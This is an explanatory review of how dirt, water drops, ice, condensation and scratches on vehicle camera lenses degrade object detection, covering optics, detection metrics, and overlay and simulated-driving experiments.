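# Effects of lens contamination, obstruction and scratches on object detection in camera-based automated driving

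## Vehicle cameras, what fouls them, and how detection is scored

Self-driving cars, and cars that only help a driver brake or stay in lane, find other road users largely by running an object detector on camera images. An object detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object in an image and labels its class, such as car or pedestrian. It can use only the light that reaches the camera's image sensor, and that light first passes through glass that collects mud, dust, water and ice. Engineers call this removable matter lens contamination, or soiling, whether it is on the outer lens, the cover glass or the windscreen. Obstruction, or blockage, is a broader term for anything on or in the optics that stops light from part of the scene reaching the sensor properly, including scratches and cracks.

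Many vehicles also carry radar, and some carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Both cope better with dirt than cameras do. In *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) rated the effect of contamination on each sensor from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false detections or outright failure). They gave radar a 2, lidar a 3 and cameras a 5. These ratings are a survey's judgement and don't come from a single experiment, but engineers at the parts supplier Valeo also wrote in *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) that soiling degrades the performance of cameras much more than that of other sensors.

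### Where the cameras sit

Volvo Cars' owner page *Locations of cameras, sensors and radar units* describes a current layout. One forward-facing camera is inside the car at the top centre of the windscreen. The others are outside, with one on each door mirror, one in the front emblem and one at the centre of the rear.

Windscreen cameras are better protected from dirt than rear cameras. Andrew Whydell of the supplier TRW Automotive told WardsAuto, a trade publication, in about 2015 that forward cameras for driver assistance have to sit behind the glass and within the area that the wipers clean. It helps that the driver wants a clear view through the same glass. Rear cameras cannot have this protection. Jennifer Shaw, an engineer at Ford, told the same publication that US rules require the rear camera to see cones placed low on the ground behind the bumper, so it has to sit low and as far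 back as possible. In practice it sticks out and gets wet and dirty.

The rear camera is also exposed to the heaviest spray. The 3DS Blog, run by an engineering-software vendor, divides dirt by origin into rain that lands directly, mud and water thrown up by other traffic, and spray from the car's own tyres. The front tyres leave a deposit along the body side between the wheels, while spray from the rear tyres is the main source of dirt on rear surfaces. Uřičář and colleagues found that outside cameras at the front and rear were more likely to be soiled than those at the sides.

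Tests of whole cars are consistent with the front camera being sheltered. *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), from the American motoring club AAA, reports no collisions in emergency-braking runs with a dirty windscreen at 25 or 35 mph, and only minor changes in lane keeping. Emergency braking often uses radar too, so these results are weak evidence about the camera's detector alone. The camera still depends on clear glass. Volvo Cars heats the patch in front of it and tells owners not to use ice scrapers there, because scratches can limit what the camera detects.

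### What gets in the way

The most common classification is based on how soiling affects the image. Uřičář and colleagues label a region of an image opaque if nobody could tell what is behind the soiling, and transparent if the scene is blurred or deformed but its colours are still visible. The substance alone does not determine the class. According to *WoodScape* (2019), a paper on a driving dataset, mud and dust usually cause opaque soiling, and water and ice usually cause transparent soiling, but water often causes opaque patches too. Snow can change class while it is on the lens. Zhang and colleagues describe flakes that melt into slush on contact and then refreeze into an opaque layer.

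Where the contamination sits and whether it can be removed matter more for maintenance. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists what can go wrong in each part of a vehicle camera. Dirt on the outermost lens comes off with cleaning. Dirt on an inner lens looks much the same in the image but takes longer to remove and sometimes needs a specialist. Dust on the image sensor also causes similar spots. The table combines the paper's list with the opaque and transparent classes.

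| What gets in the way | Where | Usual look in the image | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud, dust, dirt | Outer glass | Opaque patches | Washing |
| Water drops | Outer glass | Transparent, at times opaque | Wiping, drying, blowing off |
| Ice and snow | Outer glass | Transparent or opaque | Heat or warm water |
| Condensation | Lens, or inside the camera body | Haze and halos | Heating; inside the body it can disable the camera |
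| Scratches and cracks | Outer or inner lens, windscreen | Lines or more complicated patterns | Usually a new part |
| Dust inside the camera | Inner lens or sensor | Small spots or shadows | Specialist cleaning |

When a stone cracks the glass, the crack breaks up the image and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, may also let in moisture.

Safety engineers classify the same problems by cause, though not all in the same way. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies a cracked lens as a hardware fault, and mud or insects on the protective surface as environmental faults. The distinction determines which standard applies. ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed, such as mud covering a working camera.

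A second scheme comes from *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which identifies 30 "noise factors", or sources of disturbance to the camera's output. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) adapts the list, placing contaminants, obstructions and lens scratches under "usage", dirt that works its way into the camera under "change over time", and distortion by the curved windscreen under "system interaction". It also grades severity, so that a scratch is "low" if the perception software tolerates it and "high" if it impairs object detection. The grades are based on these outcomes and don't specify a scratch's length, depth or area, so someone still has to measure how much scratching the software can tolerate.

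### From image to boxes

The detector receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Layers of small filters, whose values the network learned from labelled images, turn this grid into maps of features. Early layers detect edges and texture, and later layers detect larger parts such as wheels or legs. The network uses these maps to compute many candidate boxes, thousands in some designs. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, an objectness value (how likely it is to contain any object) and a confidence for each class.

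The object score is objectness multiplied by class confidence, so a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a car confidence of 0.8 scores 0.72. The software then discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold and, where several boxes cover the same object, normally keeps only the one with the highest score. Detectors in the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family produce positions and classes in a single pass. Some newer versions, such as YOLOv8, have no separate objectness value and use the class confidence as the score.

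Detectors discard boxes that score below a confidence threshold, so dirt can lower a score without changing the output until the score crosses that threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a smear might lower a pedestrian's score from 0.70 to 0.55 and leave the box in place, but a little more dirt could remove it.

### Scoring the boxes

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, the boxes that people or a simulator have placed around the real objects. They measure the fit with intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a true box is 100 pixels wide and a predicted box of the same size is shifted sideways by 20 pixels, the boxes share 80 pixels of width and together span 120, so the IoU is 0.67. The IoU needed to count as a detection depends on the benchmark. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues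 (2025), in *EPSM*, give 0.5 and 0.7 as the common thresholds. The shifted box would count as a detection at 0.5 but not at 0.7.

A box that matches a real object is a true positive (TP), a box that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a box is a false negative (FN). Three measures follow:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of boxes that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector finds.
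- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a mean that stays low if either one is low.

Plain accuracy is of no use here, since it would require a count of all the places where the detector correctly drew nothing.

Suppose an image shows ten cars and the detector returns nine boxes. The table lists them in order of object score.

| Rank | Object score | Real car? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
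|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.91 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.88 | yes | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.84 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.71 | no | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.66 | yes | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.58 | yes | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.41 | no | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.33 | yes | 0.78 | 0.70 |

With all nine boxes included, seven are correct, two are false and three cars are missed, which gives a precision of 0.78, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.74. A threshold of 0.5 leaves only the top seven boxes, raising precision to 0.86 and lowering recall to 0.60. Precision and recall therefore depend on the threshold.

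Average precision (AP) removes that dependence by taking the area under the curve of precision against recall. The usual method first replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or any higher one, which smooths out the dips. For the ten cars, this gives 0.1 × (4 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.86 + 0.78), or about 0.65, with the three missed cars adding nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Its suffix shows how closely a box must match the object. In mAP50, a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP50–95 averages the result over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted box above would count at four of those thresholds. If a detector still finds every object behind a wet lens but draws looser boxes, its mAP50–95 can fall substantially even though its mAP50 stays the same.

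The KITTI benchmark, built on street images from Karlsruhe, samples precision at 40 recall levels and requires 70 percent overlap for cars, as Ceccarelli and Secci explain. Its AP values are therefore not directly comparable with mAP50 values from other benchmarks.

AP also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If a film of dirt halved every score in the table, the AP would still be 0.65, but a car with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would discard all nine boxes. Object score and recall at a stated threshold therefore provide information that mAP omits.

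### What an average hides

All these measures count every object equally. Suppose nine of the ten objects are parked cars and the tenth is a pedestrian stepping off the kerb just ahead. A detector that finds the cars and misses the pedestrian has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95. mAP scores each class separately, so it would reveal the miss in this one image, but in a test set with a thousand pedestrians the same miss would lower pedestrian recall by only 0.1 percentage points.

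Gamerdinger and colleagues used a simulated accident in which a car approaches a junction and its perception system misses a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while their own safety score drops from 0.74 to 0.04. That score weights each object by how soon a collision threatens and how badly it would injure someone. The detections came from a statistical sensor model, so the example shows a weakness of F1, not how a real detector performs. An earlier metric gave similar results with real detectors. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), the detector YOLOv3 reached a precision of 0.82 in one scenario but a safety score of only 0.14. Conventional scores can also understate safety. In a rural scene with just two objects, the detectors received lower conventional scores for missing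 a distant one that had no bearing on safety.

Contamination is worse than random error because a patch of dried mud stays at the same place in the image and can hide the same approaching cyclist frame after frame. If a detector's misses were scattered, it would probably detect the cyclist in the next frame.

### Dirty glass and bad weather

Rain, fog and airborne dust also degrade camera images. They are a different problem from dirt on the lens, although much of the literature treats them together. Fog lies between the car and the scene, so it hides distant objects more than near ones and covers the whole view fairly evenly. A drop on the lens affects one part of the image and stays there as the scene moves past. A cleaning system can reverse soiling, as *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) notes, but it cannot clear fog.

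Weather that obscures the scene can also contaminate the lens. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensing at railway crossings, describes how falling drops scatter light before it reaches the camera and how drops on the lens blur parts of the image. Fog can also leave condensation on the glass. An image labelled "rain" may contain either effect or both. Some papers merge the two, such as *SoildNet* (2019), which counts fog as a type of soiling alongside mud, oil and grass. Possenti and colleagues list fog, airborne dust, condensation and window contamination separately, which is more useful for working out how much of a detection loss a clean lens would have prevented.

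### Coverage, type and position

Experiments on lens contamination vary three quantities. The first is coverage, the share of the glass or of the image that the contamination affects. These shares differ because a speck so close to the lens is out of focus, and its blurred shadow is not the same size as the speck itself. Some researchers count painted pixels over the whole frame. Uřičář and colleagues have people outline the soiled regions by hand, then compute the covered percentage of each tile in a grid. A coverage figure such as 20 percent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how coverage was defined.

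The type of contaminant can matter as much as the amount. AAA recorded no collisions when the windscreen was dirty, but under simulated rain 17 percent of braking runs at 25 mph and 33 percent at 35 mph ended in a collision. The effect also depends on the task. In an example from *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022), the detector still finds a bus behind a water drop, but the software that marks out the road surface fails badly in the same region. Li, Chan and colleagues applied obstruction and windscreen distortion separately and then together, and found that the combined loss was not the sum of the separate losses.

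Which objects the contamination obscures depends on its position in the image. In an image of 1280 by 800 pixels, a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall fills about 0.1 percent of the frame. An opaque spot of that size causes a missed detection if it covers the pedestrian, but has no effect on detection if it covers only sky.

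## How dirt, drops and scratches on a lens change the image

A car's camera focuses on the road, from a few metres ahead to the horizon. Dirt on the cover glass is only millimetres from the lens, so it is far out of focus and appears as a soft smudge much larger than the dirt. How much the smudge hides depends mainly on how wide the dirt is compared with the lens opening.

### Why a speck can dim a wide area and hide nothing

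The entrance pupil is the lens opening as it appears from the front. Light from one distant point reaches the camera as a bundle of parallel rays as wide as the pupil, and the lens focuses the bundle to one point on the sensor. A speck on the glass blocks only the rays that hit it. If the speck is narrower than the pupil, the other rays pass around it and still form the point, slightly dimmer. Bundles from neighbouring directions cross the glass at slightly different places, so the speck blocks some of the rays in many bundles.

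For example, an opaque round speck 1 mm wide might sit on glass 5 mm in front of the centre of a pupil 3 mm wide. Area grows with the square of width, so the speck blocks at most (1/3)², or 11 percent, of any bundle, which dims part of the image without hiding anything in the scene. A bundle arriving at an angle θ from straight ahead crosses the glass 5 × tan θ mm off centre. It misses the speck once that shift exceeds 2 mm, half the combined width of speck and pupil. The loss is therefore 11 percent out to about 11 degrees on each side, then falls to zero at about 22 degrees.

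With a pupil of 0.6 mm, as in a small fisheye camera, the same speck is wider than the bundle of light. It blocks all the light within 2.3 degrees of straight ahead and some of it out to 9 degrees. At 20 metres, it completely hides a circle 1.6 metres across, nearly the height of an adult.

Dirt affects a smaller part of the image when it is farther from the camera. If the camera with the 3 mm pupil sits 50 mm behind a windscreen, a 1 mm speck on the glass still blocks at most 11 percent of the light, but its smudge extends only 2.3 degrees to each side. A bird dropping 10 mm wide on that windscreen would hide everything within 4 degrees of its centre.

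Reg Willson of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the same geometry to create artificial dust for testing machine-vision software. His model, described in NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008), calculates the share of each pixel's cone of light that the particles block and darkens the pixel by that share. The results resembled photographs of a white target taken through a dusty lens at f/11, f/16 and f/22. Narrowing the aperture from f/11 to f/22 halves the pupil's width, so a small speck darkens a smaller area of the image but blocks four times the share of light there. The model leaves out the light that dust scatters into the image.

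### The blending model

A short formula covers both the dimming and the added light at each pixel:

image = (1 − a) × scene + a × dirt colour

Here *a* is the share of the pixel's light bundle that the contamination intercepts, from 0 for clean glass to 1 where no light from the scene gets through. In the example with the 3 mm pupil, *a* is 0.11 at the centre of the smudge. The dirt colour is the light that the contamination itself sends towards the sensor. *Adherent Raindrop Modeling, Detection and Removal in Video* (You, Tan and colleagues, 2016) uses this formula for raindrops. *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders* (Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues, 2009) uses a similar formula for dirt, but in place of *a* it has the share of light that gets through.

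Dirt that blocks a fraction *a* of the light from the scene multiplies brightness differences by 1 − *a*, whatever the dirt's colour. Suppose a pedestrian has a brightness of 60 and the road behind has 100. Dirt with a brightness of 90 and an *a* of 0.11 changes these to 63 and 99, which leaves the outline clear. With an *a* of 0.8 they become 84 and 92, a gap of 8 instead of 40. The outline is faint but still there, as is the fine detail, because the smudge varies too smoothly to blur the scene behind it. Gu and colleagues relied on this to restore photographs taken through a lens smeared with house dust and fingerprints. Restoration amplifies the noise, fivefold where *a* is 0.8, and cannot recover anything where *a* is 1.

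The colour that dirt adds to an image depends on the lighting. To isolate it, Gu and colleagues projected shifted checkerboards onto a scene and photographed them through a dirty lens. The black squares gave off almost no light, so any brightness there came from the dirt. This brightness depended on the pattern of the dirt and the total light reaching the lens, not on what was directly behind each smear. A check against a fully lit photograph agreed to within 0.6 percent on average. Their estimate of the surrounding light differed at least fourfold between outdoor and indoor photographs taken with the same dirty lens, so the same smear can darken an image in one place and brighten it in another. The simple version of their model fails when the sun shines on the lens, because the scattered light then has a strong direction.

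### Drops as small lenses

Water bends light instead of blocking it. A drop on flat glass has one flat side and one curved side, like a simple magnifying lens. *Study of magnification and angular resolution of a single water droplet* (Chakhnashvili and Bakhtadze, 2025) gives its focal length as R/(n − 1), where R is the radius of the curved side and n is the refractive index, about 1.33 for water. This is about three times the radius, or 4.5 mm for a radius of 1.5 mm. Light from the distant scene focuses close behind the drop and then spreads out again, so a camera focused on the road cannot form a sharp image from it.

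Through a pinhole, each drop would show a tiny wide-angle view of the surroundings. You et al. found that drops shrink the scene by a factor of about 20 to 30, so a pedestrian 60 pixels tall would be two or three pixels tall inside the drop. An ordinary aperture blurs this view, so each affected pixel receives a mixture of light from a large part of the scene, and the "dirt colour" in the blending formula becomes a local average of sky, road and buildings. A drop can also bend light from a lamp or the sun into pixels that should be dark, and saturate them.

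According to *Waterdrop Stereo* (2016), the view through a drop depends on the distance of the scene, the drop's shape and the camera's optics. The drop's shape depends partly on the surface of the glass. The contact angle is the angle between the glass and the edge of the drop, measured through the water. Water spreads out on hydrophilic glass, where this angle is small, and beads up on hydrophobic glass, where it is large. In *Effect of Droplet Contamination on Camera Lens Surfaces*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured contact angles of 66 degrees on bare glass and 112.5 degrees on glass with a hydrophobic coating.

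These angles strongly affect how much area a drop covers. If each drop is part of a sphere, 3 microlitres of water make a drop 2.7 mm wide on the bare glass and just under 2 mm wide on the coated glass. Seen from the front, the drop on the bare glass covers twice the area. Centred in front of the 3 mm pupil, it would intercept 84 percent of the light from straight ahead, compared with 42 percent for the drop on the coated glass.

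Chakhnashvili and Bakhtadze consider the spherical approximation correct only for drops less than about 2.7 mm wide, because gravity flattens larger ones. They also found that larger drops formed poorer images. Their glass was horizontal, whereas drops on an upright cover glass also sag. You et al. object that part of a sphere matches only a small portion of real raindrop shapes. Kim et al. saw single drops slide off upright glass once they exceeded 5 microlitres on the coated surface and 10 microlitres on the bare one.

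### How scratches spread light

A fine scratch blocks very little light. A scratch 0.05 mm wide running right across the 3 mm pupil covers about 2 percent of the opening, and the light loss has soft edges, as it does with a smudge. Ceccarelli and Secci represent a scratched lens by drawing an extra line in the image, but a scratch this fine on the outer glass would not normally produce such a sharp line, and in soft daylight it might have no visible effect.

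The greater problem is scattered light. Wu, He and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal*, start from the point spread function, the image that a lens forms of a single point of light. For a good clean lens it is a small dot. Scratches and dust disturb the light wave as it passes through the aperture, and part of the light fans out to other pixels. The calculation is

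point spread function = |F{P}|²

where P describes how each part of the aperture changes the wave's strength and timing, and F is the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different widths. Wu and colleagues added random dots and lines to 125 simulated apertures and computed the resulting images for wavelengths across the visible spectrum. Scratches cause bright streaks that radiate from the lamp, each at right angles to its scratch. Dust adds rainbow-like colours, and scattering in general can leave a haze that lowers contrast around the lamp. *Flare7K* (2022) uses the same mathematics for night photographs and attributes a shimmer around lamps to line-like scratches or an aperture with straight edges.

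Wu and colleagues treat this flare as light added to an otherwise unchanged image, since the main rays lose so little light. This works only if pixel values are proportional to the amount of light. Ordinary image files store brightness on a curve, so they approximately reversed the curve before adding the flare. The blending formula also requires proportional values, so a dirt pattern pasted into an ordinary image file only approximates real dirt.

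A lens without scratches also produces flare, so a bright spot near a headlight does not prove that the glass is damaged. Bare glass reflects about 4 percent of the light at each surface, and coated glass reflects less than 1 percent. Light that reflects twice inside the lens can form bright discs or arcs, and a lens with five glass elements has 45 pairs of surfaces where this can happen.

Small scratches on otherwise smooth glass may also matter less than they appear to. In *Stray-light implications of scratch/dig specifications*, Lewis, Ledebuhr and Bernt (1991) measured surfaces with defects below "40-20", a standard inspection grade for scratches and pits, and found no catastrophic increase in scattering compared with a well-polished surface. But they warned that the grade does not account for microscopic roughness, which also scatters light. A windscreen dulled by sand and wipers could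 therefore scatter a lot of light without having a prominent scratch.

*Scattering from Particulate Contaminants* shows that dust on a camera's optics can scatter sunlight into the image even when the sun is outside the field of view. Engineers call scattered light veiling glare when it lowers contrast across the whole image. *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007) traces it to repeated scattering inside the optics, the camera body and the sensor, so cleaning the lens does not remove all of it.

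### Measuring lost sharpness

Researchers usually measure the loss of sharpness with the modulation transfer function (MTF), which shows how much contrast survives at each level of detail. The test pattern can be light and dark stripes. Their contrast is (brightest − darkest) / (brightest + darkest), and the MTF is the contrast of fine stripes divided by that of very coarse ones. Imatest's *Sharpness*, a guide from a maker of camera-testing software, defines MTF50 as the stripe frequency at which this ratio falls to 50 percent. Frequency is often given in cycles per pixel, where one cycle is a light stripe plus a dark stripe. An MTF50 of 0.25 cycles per pixel means stripes two pixels wide keep half their contrast.

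Instead of stripes, most laboratories photograph a slanted edge, a straight boundary between a dark and a light area that is tilted slightly from the pixel grid. Because of the tilt, each row of pixels crosses the boundary at a slightly different point, and software combines the rows into one finely sampled profile of the change from dark to light. The slope along this profile shows how far the lens spreads a thin line, and the Fourier transform of the slope gives the MTF. ISO's *Digital cameras* (2024), the fifth edition of ISO 12233, makes the edge-based algorithm a binding part of the method.

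MTF50 is much more sensitive to some kinds of contamination than to others. An even haze lowers the contrast of fine and coarse stripes by the same factor. Because MTF50 depends only on the ratio between the two contrasts, it can stay the same while a pedestrian fades into the background. An opaque, out-of-focus speck can also leave MTF50 almost unchanged.

A drop has a much greater effect because it adds a heavily blurred image to the sharp one. The bead described above, which covers 42 percent of the pupil, leaves fine stripes with 58 percent of their original MTF, and MTF50 falls to the frequency at which the clean lens had an MTF of 86 percent. The flatter drop leaves fine stripes with only 16 percent of their original MTF, so MTF50 falls almost to zero. This simple calculation predicts a sudden fall in MTF50 once a drop covers more than half of the pupil, and Kim and colleagues did measure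 larger losses on the bare glass than on the coated glass.

MTF50 has other weaknesses. Imatest points out that sharpening software in the camera raises it, which can be misleading. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) argues that MTF and refractive power, another common measure of windscreen quality, are not enough to judge the glass in front of a camera that supplies images to AI software.

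### Why coverage of the glass is not coverage of the image

Different measures of coverage can give very different values for the 1 mm speck. The table assumes a round image that extends 27 degrees to each side, with the glass still 5 mm from the pupil. The first row includes only the part of the glass that image-forming light passes through.

| Measure for the same 1 mm speck | 3 mm pupil | 0.6 mm pupil |
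|---|---|---|
| Share of the glass covered | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Share of the image dimmed at all | 64% | 10% |
| Share of the image fully hidden | 0% | 0.6% |
| Light lost, averaged over the image | 4% | 4% |

The 64 percent in the table's second row depends on how faint a smudge can be and still count. In one test, You and colleagues counted a pixel as part of a raindrop if *a* was above 0.1. With that cut-off, the figure falls to 21 percent.

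Kim and colleagues measured coverage as the share of a 30 mm wide disc on the glass that drops occupied. Drops covering 20 percent of that disc can leave every object partly visible, while opaque spots painted over 20 percent of an image's pixels remove a fifth of the picture.

The effect of dirt also depends on how it is spread over the lens. Fine dust spread evenly over 30 percent of the glass blocks about 30 percent of the light to every pixel, and in daylight a longer exposure can make up for much of the loss. A single patch of mud covering the same area can completely hide part of the scene.

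### Distant objects, near objects and night driving

Opaque dirt affects small, distant objects most. With the 0.6 mm pupil, the speck completely hides an area 8 percent as wide as the distance to the object. Beyond about 21 metres, it can hide all of a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall. At 10 metres, the hidden area is only 0.8 metres wide, less than half the width of a car. With the 3 mm pupil, the same speck should make little difference at either distance by day.

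Blur also affects small objects first. If a drop lowers MTF50 from 0.25 to 0.05 cycles per pixel, stripes must be ten pixels wide to keep half their contrast. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide has legs narrower than that, so they fade or merge. On a nearby car 300 pixels wide, the windows and the shadow under the body are much larger than the blur. A detector's response can't be predicted from optics alone, because it depends on which features the network learned to use.

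Dirt that blocks light matters more at night, when pixels collect few photons. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, calculate that a typical small pixel collects only a few dozen photons from the darker parts of a night scene in a 16-millisecond exposure. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects 36 on average, the count varies by about 6. A pedestrian 20 percent darker than the background lowers the count by about 7, just more than that variation. Dirt that blocks half the light reduces the difference to 3.6 photons but the variation only to 4.2, so the pedestrian no longer stands out in a single pixel. Averaging over many pixels helps, again more for large objects than for small ones.

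Headlights make scattering much more serious. A lamp can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark area beside it. If scratches send just one hundred-thousandth of a lamp pixel's light to a dark pixel, that pixel receives as much stray light as scene light, and its contrast halves. In daytime, with a background a thousand times brighter than that dark area, the same stray light would add only 0.1 percent. Holtmann writes in *Mechanism Of Defect Creation On Sheet Glass By Particle Impact* that human drivers notice unlit objects much later at night through a windscreen pitted by small particles.

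Flare from headlights can still hide part of a rider when the camera uses a longer exposure. Liu and colleagues compared night photographs from a phone with simulated images in which riders had headlights behind them. As the exposure rose from 5 to 40 milliseconds, the riders became easier to see, but the flare also grew, and at 40 milliseconds it covered a significant part of them. Some automotive sensors have a second, much less sensitive detector in each pixel. In the simulation, the second detector restored contrast where flare had saturated the main one and made a motorcyclist easier to see.

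## Experiments that overlay dirt, rain, ice and scratches on clean images

The cheapest way to test how a dirty lens affects a detector is to add the dirt in software. Researchers draw mud or water over road images from a clean camera, then run the same detector on both versions. The traffic, lighting and ground-truth boxes are identical, so any change in the score comes from the overlay. If they compared separate drives with a clean and a dirty lens instead, the traffic would also differ. The method's weakness is that drawn dirt may not affect the image the way dirt on glass does.

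### A catalogue of camera failures

Ceccarelli and Secci applied this method to most of the things that can go wrong with a vehicle camera. The detectors they used date from about 2016 to 2020, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between dirt, scratches and rain are still informative.

Ceccarelli and Secci began with failure modes and effects analysis, a routine method in reliability engineering. The engineer lists how each part of a device can fail, traces the cause and effect of each failure, and ranks the failures by likelihood and severity. Ceccarelli and Secci applied the method to the lens, camera body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. They had no data to rate the risks, so they left out the ranking and ran experiments partly to make up for it.

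The experiments cover 130 failure configurations. Of these, 64 simulate a contaminated or damaged lens, using 36 pictures of dirt, 16 of scratched or broken lenses, 5 of rain, 4 of ice and 3 of condensation. The dirt pictures also represent dust on the sensor, which looks similar. Another 25 configurations blur the image, 10 alter its brightness, and many of the rest imitate electronic faults such as dead pixels. To simulate contamination, a program overlays the picture on each road image, and the picture's transparency determines how much of the road shows through. This is the blending model with a fixed dirt colour and a manually chosen pattern.

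Ceccarelli and Secci ran six car detectors on road images from KITTI. FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and a variant of SqueezeDet built on the ResNet50 network use one camera. DSGN and Disp R-CNN use two cameras side by side (a stereo pair) and estimate distance by comparing the two views. They put the overlay on only one of these views, so the stereo detectors always had a clean image as well, and their results are not comparable with those of the other four.

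### Losses in car detection

The table shows the range of average precision (AP) across the four single-camera detectors.

| Overlay | Number of pictures | Average AP | AP with the worst picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86–89% | – |
| Dirt | 36 | 84–88% | 74–78% |
| Scratched or broken lens | 16 | 82–87% | 60–72% |
| Rain | 5 | 67–74% | 21–41% |

Ceccarelli and Secci looked for cases in which AP stayed within 5 percent of its value on clean images, and concluded that most detectors tolerated most of the dirt and scratch pictures well. Rain lowered AP much more, and the worst rain picture reduced it by more than half for all four detectors.

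The averages depend on which pictures were in the collection. An average of 70 percent for rain could come from four pictures that leave AP at 82 percent and one that cuts it to 21. The pictures also have no coverage figures, so the table can't be used to determine how much dirt is tolerable. The table does show that "scratched" is not a useful category on its own, because one scratched lens may barely reduce a detector's AP while another may reduce it by a quarter.

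Ice and condensation severely affected all six detectors in the worst cases. The effect depended strongly on how much of the image the crystals or haze covered. The stereo detectors performed better with condensation than with ice, probably because condensation is more transparent.

A second camera helped Disp R-CNN detect cars, but helped less with locating them in three dimensions. Its AP for two-dimensional boxes averaged 90 percent with dirt, 89 percent with scratches and 84 percent with rain. For three-dimensional boxes, which also require the right distance, AP was 58 percent on clean images, 48 percent on average with rain and 27 percent with the worst rain picture. Stereo systems estimate distance by matching the same point in both views, and raindrops drawn over one view probably disrupt the matching. Small changes in the three-dimensional score mean little, though, since even a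 black line down the middle of the image raised it from 58 to 63 percent.

Ceccarelli and Secci tested blur and flare separately from contamination. When they averaged each pixel over a block of 10 by 10 pixels, no detector had an AP above 60 percent, even though a person could still make out the cars. Real drops blur the scene behind them, whereas a pasted picture of drops only covers it, so real rain on the lens could do more harm than an overlay with the same drops.

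Lens flare cut AP from 87 to 60 percent for FastBox, the least affected single-camera detector, and from 89 to 57 percent for SqueezeDet+, the most affected. These losses are much larger than the average loss from the scratch pictures. Real scratches harm detection mainly by scattering light from lamps or the sun, but the scratch pictures contain only the visible marks. The small average loss they caused is therefore poor evidence of how scratches affect detection at night or under a low sun.

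Most of the old detectors also fell below 10 percent AP when the images were converted to greyscale, even though this hid no objects. They had not been trained on altered colours, so some of the loss from a brown or bluish overlay could come from the unfamiliar tint. A detector trained on varied colours might do better with the same dirt.

### Driving with a damaged camera

Missing a car in one frame doesn't necessarily cause a crash, and software can steer off the road even when it detects every car. Ceccarelli and Secci therefore added the failures to the camera of a simulated vehicle in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The test is closed-loop, meaning the software's steering changes where the car goes and therefore the next image.

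The driving agent is a neural network that receives one image of 384 by 160 pixels and the car's speed. It predicts a path of five points on the image. A simpler program converts these points into positions on the road and then into steering, throttle and braking. The agent's training data included images with missing pixels, blur, noise and changed colours.

The agent drove 150 runs with clean images and repeated them with each of 17 failures, for a total of 2,700 runs or about 80 hours of simulated driving. A third of the runs went straight, a third included one turn and a third were longer trips with several turns. The town always contained 50 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, all starting from the same places in each repetition. A run ended at the first collision, or when the car had taken longer than the route would take at an average of 10 km/h.

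With clean images, the agent had 4 collisions, all on the longer trips. It had barely more with a single dead pixel (5) or faint stripes across the image (6). The worst results came from a black image, blur, noise, condensation and a scratched lens. Even with a black image, some straight runs succeeded because the car drove ahead and nothing was in its way, so success on an easy route is not evidence that the agent can see.

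Most collisions happened in turns. The agent could usually still avoid a vehicle directly in front, but it could no longer work out a proper path. AAA found something similar when it sprayed water onto the windscreens of real cars to imitate rain. The cars crossed a lane marker in 69 percent of the lane-keeping runs, while at most a third of the braking runs ended in a collision. The comparison is loose because emergency braking often uses radar as well, but both tests suggest that a system can lose its path while it can still detect obstacles.

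### Why a scratched lens hurt the agent more than the detectors

The scratched lens caused one of the driving agent's worst failures, although most scratch pictures barely changed detector AP. The choice of picture may partly explain this difference. The driving test used one picture of a scratched lens, while the detectors were tested on sixteen, the worst of which cut AP to between 60 and 72 percent. If the driving test used one of the severe pictures, the results conflict less. Settling this would require comparing collisions with AP for that picture alone, not with averages over all sixteen.

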